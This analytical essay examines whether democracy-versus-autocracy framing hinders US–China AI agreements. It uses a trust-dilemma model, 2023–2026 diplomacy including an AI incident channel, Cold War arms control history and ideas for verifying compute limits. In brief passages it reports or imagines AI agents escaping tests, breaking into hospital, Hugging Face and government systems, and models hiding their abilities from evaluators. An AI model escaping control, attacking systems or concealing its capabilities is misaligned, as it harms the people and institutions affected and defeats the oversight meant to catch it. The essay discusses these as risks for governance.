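A joint slowdown, such as the one Amodei hopes for in his third step, would require American and Chinese leaders to hold back at the same time. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that this is less hopeless than it sounds, because the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. In a trust dilemma, both sides like joint restraint best, and each races only if it expects the other to.

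How much a government must trust the other side before it holds back depends on the payoffs. Suppose each government ranks the outcomes as Jervis does, valuing joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Holding back then has the higher expected value if the probability that the other side also holds back is above 2/3.

If the democracy-versus-autocracy framing makes being overtaken look worse, so that the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, then *p*, the chance that China keeps its word, has to be at least 6/7 (about 86%) for a deal to be worth accepting. Leaders who put that chance at 80% would accept a deal with the original payoffs but refuse it with the new ones.

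The framing could also lower *p*. Someone who believes that autocracies cheat might put the chance of Chinese compliance at 60%, which is too low even with the original payoffs.

The table shows how other changes affect the trust required, with joint restraint still worth 4 and a race between both still worth 2.

| Situation | Restraint alone | Racing alone | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 3 | 67% |
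| Being overtaken looks worse | −4 | 3 | 86% |
| Winning looks better | 0 | 5 | No amount is enough |
| Inspectors catch cheating early | 1 | 3 | 50% |

Inspections help because they let a country discover cheating and resume its own work before it falls far behind. Good verification could therefore offset much of the effect of hostile language.

Katzke and Futerman's model describes leaders who, like them, think a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead, and who therefore prefer joint restraint to racing alone. But a leader who expects victory to bring something like Amodei's "eternal 1991" might prefer racing alone, and for that leader the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

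### Other ways to spoil a deal

The framing could also prevent a deal that would benefit both governments. If a president has told voters that a rival threatens their freedom, opponents can call any meeting with that rival appeasement, and legislators may refuse to fund or ratify any resulting agreement.

Democracies may also work on AI safety through institutions that exclude China. Friendly governments can agree quickly on a test for dangerous models, but Chinese officials who had no part in writing the test have little reason to adopt it, and they may form their own group with other governments.

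Negotiators can also get stuck on wording. CCP officials can hardly sign a text that commits them to liberal democracy, and American officials are wary of Chinese diplomatic phrases that might seem to endorse the CCP's aims. An argument over a document's title can take up a meeting meant to settle how to report an accident.

### Whether to invite China to Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met political opposition when he invited China to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from his own party, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation. She objected that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to whatever the summit agreed.

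The quarrel over inviting China embarrassed Sunak, but he did not withdraw the invitation. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, who signed a declaration along with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. They warned that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.

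The practical measures came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies to help test new models. China was not in that group. A year later, the United States and nine other members held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, again without China.

This partly supports the critics' worry about exclusive institutions, since China joined in expressing concern but not in the testing. But membership did not strictly depend on democracy, since Singapore, which the same party has governed since 1959, belonged to both groups. There was also a security reason to exclude China, because a government that tests an unreleased model may learn how to attack or copy it. Few countries would give a military rival that opportunity, whatever its political system.

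### A meeting in Geneva and a sentence in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. American officials had said before the meeting that those restrictions were not open to negotiation. Each side published its own account of the meeting, but neither announced an agreement. There was no publicly known second round while Biden was president.

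Ideology may have soured the Geneva meeting, because much of what Americans call Chinese misuse of AI, such as mass surveillance, is an autocracy using it against its own citizens. But China's complaint was about trade restrictions.

The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build up their AI abilities. Neither resolution was binding, which probably made both easier to support.

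At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Biden had spent much of his presidency describing world politics as a contest between democracy and autocracy. China had also suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The pledge shows that the two countries can reach some agreements on AI despite harsh ideological language and a serious dispute over Taiwan.

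The agreement was easy to make, though. Neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the pledge included no inspections. Biden also had only two months left in office, so he had little to fear from critics at home. An agreement that made American laboratories slow down would have been a much better test of his willingness to accept political damage.

### Two plans in the same week

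The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. Premier Li Qiang presented the Chinese plan in Shanghai and proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI, possibly based there. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The plan called for common safety standards, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations.

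The American plan was mostly about national dominance, but its section on international bodies also recommended approaches to AI governance that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That made it awkward for American officials to welcome a Chinese-led organization, even if its work on safety was useful.

They gave a broader reason for rejecting such plans. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, an objection that would also apply to a body run by democracies.

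China's offer of cooperation also served its own interests. China can often count on support from developing countries at the United Nations, and an organization based in Shanghai would give it more influence over the rules. Democracies could have refused China's terms for that reason alone. Still, the episode matches the critics' expectation that each camp would build its own institutions, leaving laboratories in the two countries without common safety rules.

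### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and received Xi in Washington in September. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump shortly before the September visit, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. Trade negotiators have less occasion than diplomats to argue about democracy. But holding the dialogue within trade talks also exposes AI safety to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

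At the end of Xi's visit, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name for the dialogue, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council's, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI".

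The two governments disagreed over names because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The disagreement had nothing to do with democracy. To get around it, each government published its own version. This could cause trouble later. For example, a Chinese official might report that an ordinary software agent had broken into a bank, and an American official might doubt that it counted as a "super intelligence" incident.

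Beijing also repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in global AI governance, though foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The difference over who should make the rules did not prevent the agreement, because two countries can warn each other about accidents without settling who should govern AI worldwide.

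The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

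Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the hospital example, Washington could not warn Beijing if the company had told nobody about the escape. The two governments would also need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the system.

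Chinese commentators raised similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the next round of talks define "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report. Its discussion of escaped models suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese government share the American concern about loss of control.

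Small exchanges of this kind could also raise *p*. A government that promptly reported embarrassing accidents would be easier to believe when it promised to stop a dangerous training run. But each report might reveal what a secret model could do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

### What became of the November exchange

The White House had promised another exchange by November, and on 10 November Bessent described his hopes for it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". He warned against "illusions" about their differences but did not treat those differences as a reason to avoid talks.

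Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is far broader than the 2024 pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. Washington has not explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised on Centrum.cz.

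VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. In a dispute over a drone that chose its own target, Beijing could say it had never made a promise about such weapons.

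The formal AI dialogue was separate from the summit. United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November, again as part of their trade talks. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as upcoming and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no results appear to be public. The known outcome of that month's contacts is therefore an unwritten understanding about military AI, with no published rules for the incident channel.

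The quarrel over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. On 4 December, Guo used a Cold War phrase to object to export controls, complaining of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

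### Why Trump could agree to a channel

Trump's administration usually describes AI as a race that America must win, and it emphasizes democracy much less than Biden or Amodei. Critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing can point out that under Biden the two countries held one public round of AI talks and made one pledge about nuclear weapons. In 2026, the presidents discussed AI at several meetings and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Perhaps negotiation became easier when the US presented China mainly as a competitor and stopped focusing on its system of government. A government that wants the world to run on American technology can negotiate with a rival over accidents and tariffs without compromising a moral principle.

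The critics' explanation also fits the choice of negotiators. A treasury secretary who handles tariffs can treat AI as another problem for two large economies to manage. If the negotiators had met as representatives of the free world and its main enemy, they would have found the talks harder to justify at home.

But much else had changed since the 2024 Geneva talks, where officials discussed mostly hypothetical dangers. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and breached an Australian government health data portal. Those attacks would have given any American president more reason to want an incident channel, even one who talked constantly about democracy.

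Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a different explanation, which helps the case for an American lead. He says in The Straits Times that Trump has more room to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Bessent similarly said in May that China was interested in talking because of America's lead. If they are right, the agreement resulted more from the balance of power than from how Washington described the contest.

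The talks also complicate the case against race language in general. Less than two weeks before he agreed to the channel, Trump was still saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and he refused to slow American AI development. Yet talks moved faster than they had under Biden. Either race language harms diplomacy less than critics expect, or other forces outweighed its effect. Washington and Moscow also signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, when their ideological hostility was greater than that between Washington and Beijing today.

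Domestic politics may explain part of the difference. A president whose supporters consider him tough on China can meet Xi three times in a year with little risk of looking weak. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, had the same advantage when he visited Beijing in 1972. Hostile language might therefore make negotiation less politically risky for some leaders. But the advantage is personal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A successor without his reputation might find the same dialogue hard to defend.

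The critics' best evidence is probably that none of the publicly known agreements since 2023 requires either country to develop AI more slowly, accept inspections or give up a dangerous capability. An incident channel does not require the trust that joint restraint would, because even a government in an all-out race would want to know whether a break-in was an accident. Even Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

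Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offers a reason for those limits that does not depend on the framing. According to VOA, he thinks China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship can currently support. If China hopes to overtake the United States, it has reason to reject a freeze that would keep it in second place, and the United States has reason to reject an arrangement that would help China catch up. Both would have those reasons even if each considered the other's government legitimate.

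An agreement that required both sides to give up something important would reveal more about the framing's effect. Suppose the two governments considered holding back their most capable models for 60 days while both ran the same safety tests. An American president would have to tell voters why a rival deserved that much trust. Trump might refuse just because he wants to stay ahead. The example with payoffs suggests that a president who thought freedom itself was at stake would need even more trust to accept. Neither government has publicly proposed such an agreement.

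## What US–Soviet arms control shows

For more than 40 years, American and Soviet leaders described their rivalry as a contest between ways of life. They also signed agreements limiting nuclear tests, missiles and missile defences, and by the summer of 1988 Soviet inspectors were living outside a missile plant in Utah. These inspections count against the claim that a democracy cannot make a deal with an autocracy over dangerous technology. They are also a difficulty for critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, because President Reagan agreed to them after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire.

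### What the two enemies agreed

| Agreement | What it did | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Linked Moscow and Washington by teletype | Operators exchanged test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors and aircraft |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Barred nuclear states from spreading the bomb and other members from acquiring it | International inspectors at nuclear sites in countries without the bomb |
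| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Allowed each side two small missile-defence sites | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites |

Whether negotiators could ban an activity depended heavily on whether each side could detect it. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that a rival's aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion mostly produces tremors, which experts in 1963 could not always tell from those of an earthquake. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin.

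The 1972 SALT I agreement limited the United States to its existing 1,054 missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Both sides could count silos from space. They checked each other with "national technical means", mainly satellites, and set up a joint commission to handle compliance questions, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

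The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were harder to watch because many of them travelled on trucks. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna in Utah. They checked the vehicles that came out.

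The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to be friends to agree on arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage. It argues that Richard Nixon's administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. Hawks and doves could therefore support the same treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the two superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that description well, since the superpowers kept their nuclear weapons while most other countries were asked to do without them. An AI equivalent might be a promise by the United States and China to keep models that can design new pathogens away from everyone else. They could make that promise while still racing each other.

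### Making the other side's weapons safer

The superpowers also had an interest in each other's nuclear safeguards, since a rogue Soviet officer could have launched a missile at Chicago without Moscow's approval. In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately let Moscow learn about permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental launch and to tell the other at once about an accident that might start a war. The US–China channel for AI incidents follows a similar idea.

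The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* that such transfers depend on the complexity of the technology as well as on politics. An official can describe the principle of a simple lock in a speech, but helping another country fit a sophisticated lock takes long contact between engineers, who have to trust one another and may reveal how their own weapons work.

AI safety knowledge probably varies in the same way. An American lab would reveal little by telling a Chinese lab that a certain test catches models that hide their abilities. But showing how to set up the test in a particular model might require revealing that model's inner workings. Some safety techniques would also help the recipient build stronger AI. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful as well as safer.

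Such exchanges can lapse. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk. Specialists from both countries still met there in July 2026. The United States gave the Soviet Union the idea of electronic locks at one of the most hostile points in the Cold War, so hostility alone doesn't explain why official work with China was derailed. Fear was probably greater in the early 1960s.

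### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

*American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963) is the best-known example of an American president softening his language towards a communist rival. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He praised Soviet achievements in science and space, recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and argued that both countries had a deep interest in halting the arms race.

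Kennedy continued to make the ideological argument. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed world tension mainly on the communist drive to impose a system on other countries. But he also said that Americans were unwilling to impose their system on anyone, and that he had told his diplomats to avoid "purely rhetorical hostility". In terms of Haas's theory, he left the ideological distance unchanged but denied that the United States meant to act on it.

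The treaty followed within weeks, which makes it tempting to credit the speech. The full sequence is less flattering to it:

1. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev then began exchanging private letters about a test ban, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
2. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections. He would allow two or three at most, and the Americans wanted more, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts.
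3. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed sending senior negotiators to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted.
4. On 10 June, Kennedy gave the speech. In it he announced the Moscow talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.
5. On 2 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer on inspections but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.
6. On 25 July the negotiators agreed on a text, after 12 days of talks.

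The conciliatory speech came after both the crisis and Khrushchev's first concession, so it cannot have caused either, but it may have helped to close the deal. In August 1962 the Soviet Union had rejected a Western draft for much the same limited ban, and 11 months later Khrushchev accepted one. He allowed the controlled Soviet press to publish the speech, and told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Franklin Roosevelt.

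But other things had also changed in those 11 months. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with Mao Zedong's China, which gave him a reason to want calmer relations with the West. And Kennedy had paired the speech with a pause in atmospheric testing, so nobody can say what the speech would have achieved alone. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, says the crisis gave the first impetus for real arms control and calls the speech a watershed in the United States.

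The speech may have mattered most inside Washington. Kennedy and his speechwriter hid its contents from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case officials tried to stop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. To get a treaty through the Senate, Kennedy had to persuade Americans that an agreement with communists could be in their interest. He argued that even hostile nations keep the promises that serve them. That argument doesn't depend on the other side's goodwill, so someone who thinks the CCP is thoroughly untrustworthy could make the same argument about AI.

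### From the "evil empire" to the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan's record fits the critics' theory much less well. On 8 March 1983 he told a convention of evangelical Christians that the Soviet Union was "the focus of evil in the modern world". According to Time, a draft had attributed this judgement to future historians, and Reagan removed the attribution to make the line tougher. He also condemned a nuclear freeze, which many churches supported, as a concession to "an evil empire".

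The Center for History and New Media considers that the speech heightened Cold War tensions and drowned out Reagan's calls for a "constructive relationship" with Moscow. Zakheim's admiring essay *Winning the Cold War* interprets it as a step towards arms reductions. Congress had voted against money for the MX missile in late 1982 and would vote on it again in May 1983, and Reagan thought the Soviets would not agree to reductions unless he deployed it. On this account, harsh language helped him get something to bargain with. The sequence of events is compatible with this account, but the INF Treaty covered a different class of missile, so the MX cannot have been a large part of that bargain.

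Relations worsened in 1983 before they improved. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In November a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how seriously they feared an attack. Later that month American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks.

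Reagan changed his tone toward the Soviet Union in an address on 16 January 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984). He quoted Kennedy's appeal to common interests and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple. He said he had never hidden his opinion of the Soviet system, but that mutual dislike was "no reason to refuse to talk". He still criticized Moscow over Afghanistan, political prisoners and broken agreements.

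The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed Reagan's address as propaganda, and Jack Matlock, the White House adviser who had drafted it, later wrote that it had less effect on the Soviet government than he intended, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In a diary entry quoted in the note, Reagan wrote that he and his staff designed the speech to counter Soviet claims that he did not sincerely want peace. TASS was therefore partly right about the speech's purpose, even if the offer to negotiate was real.

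The two governments agreed to resume talks on nuclear weapons a year later, in January 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March. The Arms Control Association dates progress on the INF Treaty from his arrival, and notes that Moscow put forward a new plan that autumn. Reagan and Gorbachev first met in November. Reagan's warm New Year message to the Soviet people, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan’s Speech to Soviets* (1986), came after that meeting. In June 1987, six months before they signed the treaty, Reagan stood in Berlin and demanded that Gorbachev tear down the wall. He took back the phrase "evil empire" only after the signing, on a visit to Moscow in May 1988.

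Some of Reagan's softer words therefore came before relations improved and had little visible effect, while others came afterward and so could not have caused the improvement. The change of Soviet leader probably mattered more than Reagan's words, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gorbachev's predecessor had already agreed to return to the talks. The treaty also depended on West Germany. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that agreement became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to give up the country's Pershing IA missiles.

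In both cases, a frightening year came before a conciliatory speech. Kennedy spoke eight months after the missile crisis, and Reagan's advisers discussed the need for a speech in November 1983, just after the NATO exercise. Softer language may therefore be partly a result of fear. If so, treating it as an independent cause credits it with effects of the crisis. Kennedy also suspended atmospheric tests and received a useful reply in three weeks, while Reagan kept deploying missiles and was accused of making propaganda. Two cases cannot prove that conciliatory speeches need to be accompanied by concessions, but Beijing may well also respond more to a paused training run than to a warmer speech.

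### What hostility may still have cost

The agreements are good evidence against the strong form of the third effect that critics attribute to the framing, because calling the other side an enemy of freedom did not make agreement impossible. They also undermine the argument that autocracy is a reason not to negotiate at all. Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty with China as fanciful, but in 1983 he would have had good grounds to dismiss the idea of American inspectors at Votkinsk, and they were later stationed there.

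Critics can still make a weaker claim, that hostile framing delays agreements or makes them rarer or more limited. The test ban offers some support for this. The two sides had seemed close to a ban on all tests, but disagreed over whether to allow three inspections a year or about seven. A Senate that trusted Moscow more might have accepted three. Instead, both countries moved their tests underground. Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO, and the superpowers did not stop until the 1990s.

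It is hard to test whether hostile language prevented arms control agreements, because there is no full record of the treaties that politicians considered too unpopular to propose. A count of successful agreements leaves out every occasion on which a president decided that a deal with communists would lose too many votes. The Cold War shows that arms control is possible despite hostile language, but not how much more of it there would have been without the hostility.

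### Failures

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed soon after the United States and the Soviet Union had been wartime allies. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and to letting foreigners inspect its industry. The two countries never agreed on the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

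US–Soviet relations were already souring in 1946, but the order of steps in the Baruch Plan was a problem mainly because of its unequal terms rather than ideology. The plan would have required the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to give up its chance of catching up while the United States kept its advantage for an unspecified period. Chinese commentators make the same complaint about Amodei's plan for a slowdown.

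The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example for people who expect autocracies to cheat on treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. It employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although Nixon had closed the American offensive programme. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet laboratories.

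Other agreements failed because they left something out. SALT I froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States had just developed missiles that could drop several warheads on separate targets, five years before the Soviet Union did, and *SALT Treaties* says that the resulting growth in warheads seriously undercut the agreements. By the mid-1970s, 550 of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles carried three warheads each and 450 carried one, for a total of 2,100 warheads with no extra silos. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently an American briefing paper, anticipated this, giving the increase as roughly 1,100 to 2,100.

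Two governments can fully comply with an arms control agreement and still race. By later estimates, the Soviet Union had about 12,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds in 1970, soon after the SALT talks began, and about 30,000 in 1980. The total American stockpile fell slightly, from about 26,000 to 24,000, because the United States retired more old short-range weapons than it added long-range warheads. SALT isn't to blame for the increases, since both sides might have built even more without it.

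The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process of arms control that it avoids confronting opponents who cheat. It also doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. Documents from the National Security Archive (2013) partly support the first complaint, but they show possible breaches by both sides. After 1963, American and Soviet underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas across borders, and both governments escaped public criticism for it.

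In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew. American intelligence said Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test under certain conditions, but together they produced a banned weapon. Russia denied breaking the treaty. The agreement collapsed even though Russia was no longer communist and was ideologically much closer to the United States than the Soviet Union had been when it signed.

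### Why inspections are so hard to accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains both the successes and the failures with little reference to ideology. Arms races are expensive, and an agreement that left the balance of power unchanged would save both sides money. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states don't agree, is incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. If monitoring is good enough, neither side has to trust the other or care about its intentions.

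One explanation for why rivals fail to reach arms control deals is that inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its guards stand. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. The two sides don't reach a deal when no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Leaving out the small discount for future gains, their condition for a deal without inspectors is:

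[λ + *τ*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the other state can use to reward compliance. A state that cheats loses *k* and has a chance *λ* of getting its new weapon, which would be worth *G*. If the attempt fails, the other state still has a chance *τ* of detecting it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

Suppose a state values the deal at 10 and the weapon at 60, loses 1 by trying to cheat, and has a 10% chance of succeeding. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 5. If spies would detect a failed attempt 30% of the time, the expected loss is only 3.7, so the state cheats. If satellites raise the chance of detection to 60%, the expected loss is 6.4, so it complies. Coe and Vaynman think improved satellites made a similar difference between 1964, when talks on freezing missile numbers failed, and 1972,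 when SALT I succeeded.

Verifying an INF treaty required inspectors, so the danger of revealing too much was decisive in those talks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. A sensor at the factory gate could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

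Political hostility can still matter in this theory, because it can make letting inspectors in more dangerous. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was mainly protecting his life, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that guarded him also concealed weapons programmes, so inspecting one activity would have exposed the other.

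This suggests that the democracy-versus-autocracy framing could reduce the amount of inspection that Beijing can tolerate, even if both governments want a deal. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants to end CCP rule, an American inspector in a Chinese data centre is a threat to them personally as well as to their army, because the same computers might train a powerful new model and search for dissidents. Coe and Vaynman don't apply their theory to AI in this way, and the danger in Iraq came from coup plots rather than speeches.

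### AI compared with missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors can't count the copies of an AI model, because it is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore tend to count the hardware needed to make a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a treaty around safety itself.

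If 25,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they perform 10<sup>19</sup> a second and would reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 116 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would take about 29 days. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had, and what they were doing, could therefore tell roughly whether it could have broken the limit. They would underestimate its capacity if it had smuggled chips or made them in secret.

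A limit on computation also shares a weakness with SALT I. Under that agreement, the number of launchers stayed constant while the number of warheads on each one grew. Similarly, AI developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a limit that stops dangerous models in one year might allow them three years later. Negotiators would have to revise the limit regularly, and each revision would give the two governments something new to argue about.

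Inspections that expose cheating can also expose secrets, and the trade-off is acute for AI because an inspector with full access to a data centre might copy the models in it. The INF sensor suggests a solution, a device that checks one fact and reveals nothing else. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-proof record showing that it had not taken part in an oversized training run, without disclosing what it had computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Mauricio Baker's judgement that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those "successfully managed in nuclear arms control". Much depends on those preparations, because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the device.

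Civilian use is a greater obstacle to arms control for AI than it was for missiles. Intermediate-range missiles had no civilian use, so the superpowers could destroy the entire class without harming their economies. Aircraft between the world wars are a better comparison. Coe and Vaynman describe how governments agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in full view, but not air forces, because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, lists dual use among the main difficulties, along with the fact that AI is based in software, changes quickly and has many developers. It also reports Hickey's recommendation, drawn from the INF Treaty, to make permitted AI systems technically easier to distinguish from restricted ones.

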